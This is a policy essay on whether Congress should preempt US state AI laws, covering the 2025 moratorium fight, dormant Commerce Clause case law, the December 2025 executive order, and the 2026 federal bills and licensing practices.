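No systematic evidence shows that state AI laws have slowed innovation. But few of these laws have been in force for long, and companies in Colorado never had to follow the best-known one, so researchers have had little to study. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye points to research linking the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, with fewer new apps and more concentrated markets. In one such paper, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found that about a third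 of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect and that the number of new ones fell by half. This is serious evidence that a strict rule can deter small developers. But the EU adopted the GDPR partly to replace differing national laws with a single one, so the research is not evidence against a patchwork of laws, and a badly designed federal AI law could do the same damage.

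### Competition between states

Economists who distrust regulation often like competition between governments. In a 1956 model, Charles Tiebout described residents choosing among towns according to their taxes and services. Firms can choose among states too. A factory owner who dislikes Michigan's permits can build in North Dakota. A state that overregulates loses people and firms, and its legislators learn from the loss. Broughel's research on states fits this tradition. At the Mercatus Center he helped develop State RegData, which lets researchers compare how heavily states regulate.

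Supporters of preemption think this mechanism fails for AI because a developer that leaves California for Texas must still follow California's rules to sell in California, home to about 12 percent of Americans. If the developer can't easily make a separate version for those customers, California's rules become the national ones. Thierer told Congress that some states are "far more aggressive and influential on national markets than others". Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, compares state policy to an experiment in a laboratory fume hood: "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he says in Nicastro's *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (2025).

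A California rule might cost a company $100 million, which it passes on through slightly higher prices nationwide, and bring Californians $20 million in benefits. Californians would pay only about $12 million of the cost, so their legislators would have a good reason to pass it. People in other states would pay the remaining $88 million and have no vote in California. If they got nothing in return, the country as a whole would lose $80 million.

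But if the company sells the same, safer product everywhere, people in other states benefit too. If they benefit at the same rate as Californians, the whole country would gain about $167 million, and the rule would be worth its cost. States can also regulate too little for the same reason. Many leading AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the state risks losing jobs and tax revenue over a rule that would mostly benefit people elsewhere. Congress has good reason to take an interest in a rule that affects other states, but it can't tell from those effects alone whether the rule is too strict or too weak.

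The argument is also stronger for some laws than for others. A rule on how developers test a general-purpose model is likely to affect the whole country, while a rule on how a state's own agencies use AI is not. A hospital or landlord can also often follow local rules on using AI without changing the software it buys. States can still compete and compare results on laws about the use of AI. The House text would have stopped both kinds of law.

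Supporters also criticized the quality of state laws. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) argued that legislators regretted acting too late on social media and were now rushing out poor AI bills. Colorado's retreat from its 2024 act supports that criticism. It also shows that a state can correct a mistake without Congress, though only after two years of uncertainty for companies.

### States as places to experiment, and the gap a ban would leave

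Opponents of the moratorium see mistakes like Colorado's as part of how governments learn. If several states try different rules, others can copy what works, while Congress would be making one guess for the whole country. Because AI is new, complex and hard to define, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected policymakers to need several attempts to find good rules and the right division of work between Washington and the states. It considered national security an obvious place for Congress to start, saw possible short-term value in letting states experiment with transparency rules, and judged universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now".

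Experiments are useful only if someone measures the results, which New York City largely failed to do with its hiring law. When California, New York and Illinois pass similar laws, companies save money by reusing more of their compliance work, but legislators learn less from comparing the laws.

The other main objection was that the moratorium would remove state protections without replacing them. The Brennan Center made this objection in *Congress Shouldn't Stop States from Regulating AI — Especially with No Alternative* (2025), and Jyotishi and Chung likewise warned of a regulatory vacuum in *'Big Beautiful' Reconciliation Bill Will Upend States' Bottom-Up AI Governance*. Supporters denied there would be one. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argued that most supposed AI harms are familiar legal problems in a new form, and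 that generally applicable laws already cover them.

This reply is convincing for harms that the law already recognises. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot, and *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) expected attorneys general to go on using their laws against unfair and deceptive practices whatever Congress did. The reply is less convincing for rules that make companies disclose information. General laws mostly let people sue or prosecute after a harm has occurred, and don't usually require a developer to publish its safety plans or report a dangerous incident.

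A shorter pause would have reduced the damage from any gap. In *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) thought ten years was too long and proposed a three-year pause, enacted through ordinary legislation instead of a budget bill. Three years would still have given Congress time to write a national standard, and the approaching deadline would have given companies a reason to support one. Under the House's ten-year version, states could not have enforced their new laws on advanced models until the summer of 2035 unless Congress had acted sooner.

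## Interstate commerce and the push for a national standard since July 2025

No published comment by Broughel on preemption since the Senate vote of July 2025 has surfaced, so there is no sign that his position has changed. In *An America First Federal AI Framework*, Mahmood and Burtell (2025), two of his colleagues at the America First Policy Institute, welcomed President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws but wanted the government to go after "only the most egregious state excesses". They counted Colorado's original act among those excesses and defended transparency and child safety laws in Utah and Arkansas. Broughel may not share their views.

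Since the vote, supporters of preemption have relied more on the claim that AI is interstate commerce. Some mean that Congress may set a single national rule because AI services cross state lines. Others mean that courts should strike down state AI laws even if Congress does nothing, a claim that is much harder to establish.

### What Congress may do

Lawfare quoted Representative Jay Obernolte in May 2025 as saying that "AI is very clearly an interstate commerce issue." The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued for congressional authority at greater length before the House Judiciary Committee that September. He drew on Alexander Hamilton and James Madison, who had watched the states obstruct each other's trade in the 1780s, and on a modern theory that the Constitution gives Congress power over problems the states can't solve separately.

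Few lawyers doubt that Congress has this power over commercial AI, but that doesn't show that Congress should use it. The argument also doesn't help Congress choose between a strict standard, a light one and a moratorium. It supports preempting state rules on how developers build models more strongly than it supports preempting rules on how people use them. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* defends a ban on the first kind, state laws about the design and performance of AI models.

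### What courts may do without Congress

Where Congress has not acted, companies can still challenge a state law under the dormant Commerce Clause. They have traditionally had three ways to win.

One way to challenge a state AI law under the Commerce Clause is to show that it discriminates against businesses from other states. Courts almost always strike down laws that favour local businesses in this way. A commentary by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives the example of a state that puts heavy requirements on out-of-state developers and exempts its own. The best-known state AI laws don't do this. California's rules on advanced models, for example, fall most heavily on companies based in California.

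A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail under a balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know where the fruit came from. The grower already packed them in California and would have had to build an Arizona plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the grower and held that a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

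Challengers also used to argue that a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. They relied on cases such as *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), in which the Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied local beer prices to prices in neighbouring states. A broad reading of these cases would threaten many state AI laws, because a developer that changes its model for California will often change it for everyone.

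The Court rejected the broad reading in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had lived in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so farmers in other states would bear nearly all the cost of rebuilding pens. All nine justices nevertheless agreed that effects outside a state do not automatically make its law invalid. They read the beer case and others like it as concerning states that had tried to favour their own residents. A state still can't directly regulate a deal between outsiders that has no connection to the state.

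The justices' split on the balancing test matters for AI. Five thought the pork producers had plausibly described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts should keep weighing burdens against benefits. The producers still lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, thought judges could not weigh a moral objection to cruelty against economic costs. She wrote that she would have let the case proceed if the two had been comparable.

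An AI company could try to use that opening. The benefits of a rule on automated lending, such as fewer wrongful refusals, are easier to price than the welfare of pigs. The California example from the previous section, in which a rule costs $100 million nationwide and brings Californians $20 million in benefits, would give a challenger a promising case. But the company would have to prove those figures in court, and there are almost no reliable figures for what state AI laws cost. The state would also dispute the value of preventing discrimination or a catastrophe, and a judge might decide, as Barrett did about the welfare of pigs, that it can't be measured in dollars.

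### Would the main state laws survive?

LawAI predicts that the laws named in Trump's order and the best-known state laws on frontier AI safety (the safety of the most advanced models) would probably survive a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. It thinks the Justice Department could still succeed against at least one state law, since states have passed so many.

a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* makes the opposite case. The venture capital firm, also known as Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups that would have to follow these laws. It argues that many bills, including proposals in California and New York, impose costs outside the state that far exceed the benefits inside it. Start-ups and open-source developers suffer most, in its view, because they can't easily wall off a product from one state or pass on the cost. The firm accepts that states may regulate harmful uses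 of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination.

The firm's best argument is that some products can't be kept separate by state. A pork producer can raise some pigs for California and others for everyone else, but a programmer who posts a model online for anyone to download has no practical way of keeping it out of one state. After the pork case, this difference doesn't decide whether a state law is constitutional, but it adds to the burden on interstate commerce in the balancing test. The argument matters less for the frontier laws in force, because their heaviest duties apply to large companies that control access to their own services.

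Challengers can also cite *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), a trucking case that the pork ruling left intact. The Court struck down an Illinois law requiring curved mudguards. At least 45 states allowed straight mudguards and Arkansas required them, so a trucker crossing between Illinois and Arkansas would have had to change mudguards on the way. In 1997 a federal judge in New York blocked a state law on indecent material online partly on similar grounds, comparing the internet to a railway, although later courts were more willing to uphold state internet laws. To rely on *Bibb*, an AI company would need to find two states whose requirements it could not meet at the same time. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois have much the same requirements, so they are unlikely to provide such a conflict.

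LawAI's prediction therefore seems right for those laws but less certain for a future law that imposes expensive duties on small developers who can't avoid the state.

### The lawsuit over Colorado's act

xAI's lawsuit over Colorado's 2024 act could have tested these arguments, but it stopped too early. On the day the Justice Department joined the case, about two weeks after xAI sued, Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and the court's order followed three days later. In a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, Andy Jung of TechFreedom counted this as the first victory for the department's AI Litigation Task Force.

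The victory set no legal precedent. The state stopped defending an act it was about to repeal, and the repeal in May left little to litigate unless xAI challenged the replacement. No ruling on the replacement has been reported. Jung doubted that lawsuits could solve the problem. Each one addresses a single law, and the department, which had relied on a private company to sue first, would have a harder time bringing cases by itself.

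### The defence bill and the executive order

Months after the Senate vote, on November 17, 2025, news emerged that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy, Alvarez recounts. Congress passes this bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump called that month for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. But the Institute for Law & AI noted that more and more politicians were rejecting the removal of state laws without a replacement. Congress left preemption out of the bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

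Trump signed an executive order on December 11. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. States on the list could lose part of their money from the $42 billion broadband programme that Senator Cruz had tried to use in June. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state law.

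*Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the foreign policy and security think tank CSIS, found the final order more cautious than a leaked draft. The final order put more weight on working with Congress and promised not to seek preemption of state laws on child safety, data centres and some other subjects. Those exceptions covered the bill the White House was to propose, and did not expressly limit the task force. CSIS still objected that the government was attacking state laws now and leaving the national framework for later.

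Agencies were slow to carry out most of the order. The Justice Department created its task force on January 9, 2026, but the Commerce Department and the FTC missed their March 11 deadline. Commerce still had no list by June 22, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, and the FCC could not begin until Commerce had one. The FTC proposed its statement in July.

The order could not cancel state laws by itself, and Estrada (2025) had already pointed out in the *Rutgers Law Record* that no federal statute preempts state AI regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that has contested each federal move since the order, makes the same argument in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026).

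The threat of lawsuits and lost funds may still have influenced legislators. Six months after the order, Fortune (2026) reported that states were passing more AI laws, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots, AI in employment and catastrophic risks, but that these were narrower than earlier attempts. The order is only one possible cause of this narrowing, since Colorado had begun to retreat from its broad law before Trump signed the order.

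### The White House framework and the bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework that asked Congress to preempt state laws imposing "undue burdens". The newsletter lawsnap explains in *Federal AI Preemption Sounds Simple But the Exceptions Won't Be* that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development but leave them authority over consumer protection, fraud, child safety, zoning and their own purchases of AI. The newsletter uses Colorado's law to show how hard that line would be to draw. A requirement that a software company document its training data could count as a rule about development, or as protection for the customers of a bank that uses the software.

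Critics at Just Security saw the framework as a change of tactics. They said the AI industry first argued that existing laws were enough, then turned to preemption after legislators in 38 states disagreed. The two arguments are compatible, though, because someone can believe both that existing law covers most harms and that Congress should stop states from adding to it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had brought down the 2025 moratorium, released her own draft bill that March, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Her stated aim was to fix the patchwork of state laws, and the bill would displace those that conflict with it. Supporters of light regulation strongly objected. Adam Thierer, who had urged Congress to preempt state laws, said the draft contained "countless new mandates", open-ended liability and hints of nationalising AI labs. His statement is quoted in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The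 Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*.

Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell took a less direct approach with the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have a federal centre help agencies develop voluntary best practices. In the Washington Legal Foundation commentary, Jung argues that this would let agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and so displace state law without an explicit preemption clause. That seems optimistic, because courts infer field preemption from thorough federal regulation, and voluntary advice leaves states plenty of room to impose requirements.

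The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June, was the most developed compromise. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States would keep their generally applicable laws and could still regulate how people sell and use AI. The draft would therefore probably suspend California's SB 53, but most of Colorado's new act, which concerns decisions about individuals, would probably survive, so little would change for a bank.

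The draft satisfied few people. The House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Anthropic wanted any preemption "construed narrowly, with ambiguity resolved in favor of preserving state authority".

By December 2026 the leading proposals had moved further from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy outlet Transformer, describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding safety standards for developers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside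 AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

These bills would add a federal layer to the patchwork of state laws. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing on December 2 over whether to replace that patchwork.

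### When the federal rule is the stricter one

Blackburn's draft, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act suggest that a federal law could be more burdensome than anything the states have passed, though supporters of preemption usually compare 50 state laws with one light federal law. Even Mahmood and Burtell, who want to remove barriers to innovation, would have Congress consider age checks for chatbots, reports to parents about dangerous conversations, and published information on the values built into AI systems.

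In the earlier compliance example, following one state's law costs a company $100,000, and each additional state adds $20,000 because 80 percent of the work carries over. If a federal law replaced all the state laws but cost twice as much to follow as any one of them, companies subject to more than six states' laws would save money, and those subject to fewer than six would pay more.

| States with AI rules where the company operates | Cost under state laws | Cost under the federal law | Change |
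|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $480,000 | $200,000 | saves $280,000 |
| 6 | $200,000 | $200,000 | none |
| 2 | $120,000 | $200,000 | pays $80,000 more |
| 0 | $0 | $200,000 | pays $200,000 more |

A national standard saves national companies money but raises costs for local ones, even though the argument against a patchwork of state laws is most convincing when it concerns small firms. Congress could avoid raising their costs by exempting small firms, and the Great American AI Act puts its safety duties on large developers. If the federal law is only a floor, companies save nothing on state compliance and must also pay for whatever the federal law adds.

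Licensing can burden a company with far more than paperwork because the company may not sell anything until it has a licence. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the federal government now has such a system in practice. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

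Broughel is not known to have commented on this, so the comparison with his earlier work is an inference. In "Rules for Robots" he feared that licensing would protect incumbents, and he wanted any scheme to be easy to repeal. A system that officials build from export controls and informal requests has no written expiry date, and outsiders can't check whether it works. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026). Broughel also attacked President Biden's 2023 order for stretching a wartime production law to cover AI, and a similar objection could apply here.

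His exception for catastrophic harms leaves room for a defence, since a model that makes dangerous pathogens easy to produce could qualify. The government would then have to show evidence of the danger and explain why withdrawal was better than a milder step. State governments have to pass a bill in public before imposing anything comparable, and a company that can't accept the result can still sell in other states.
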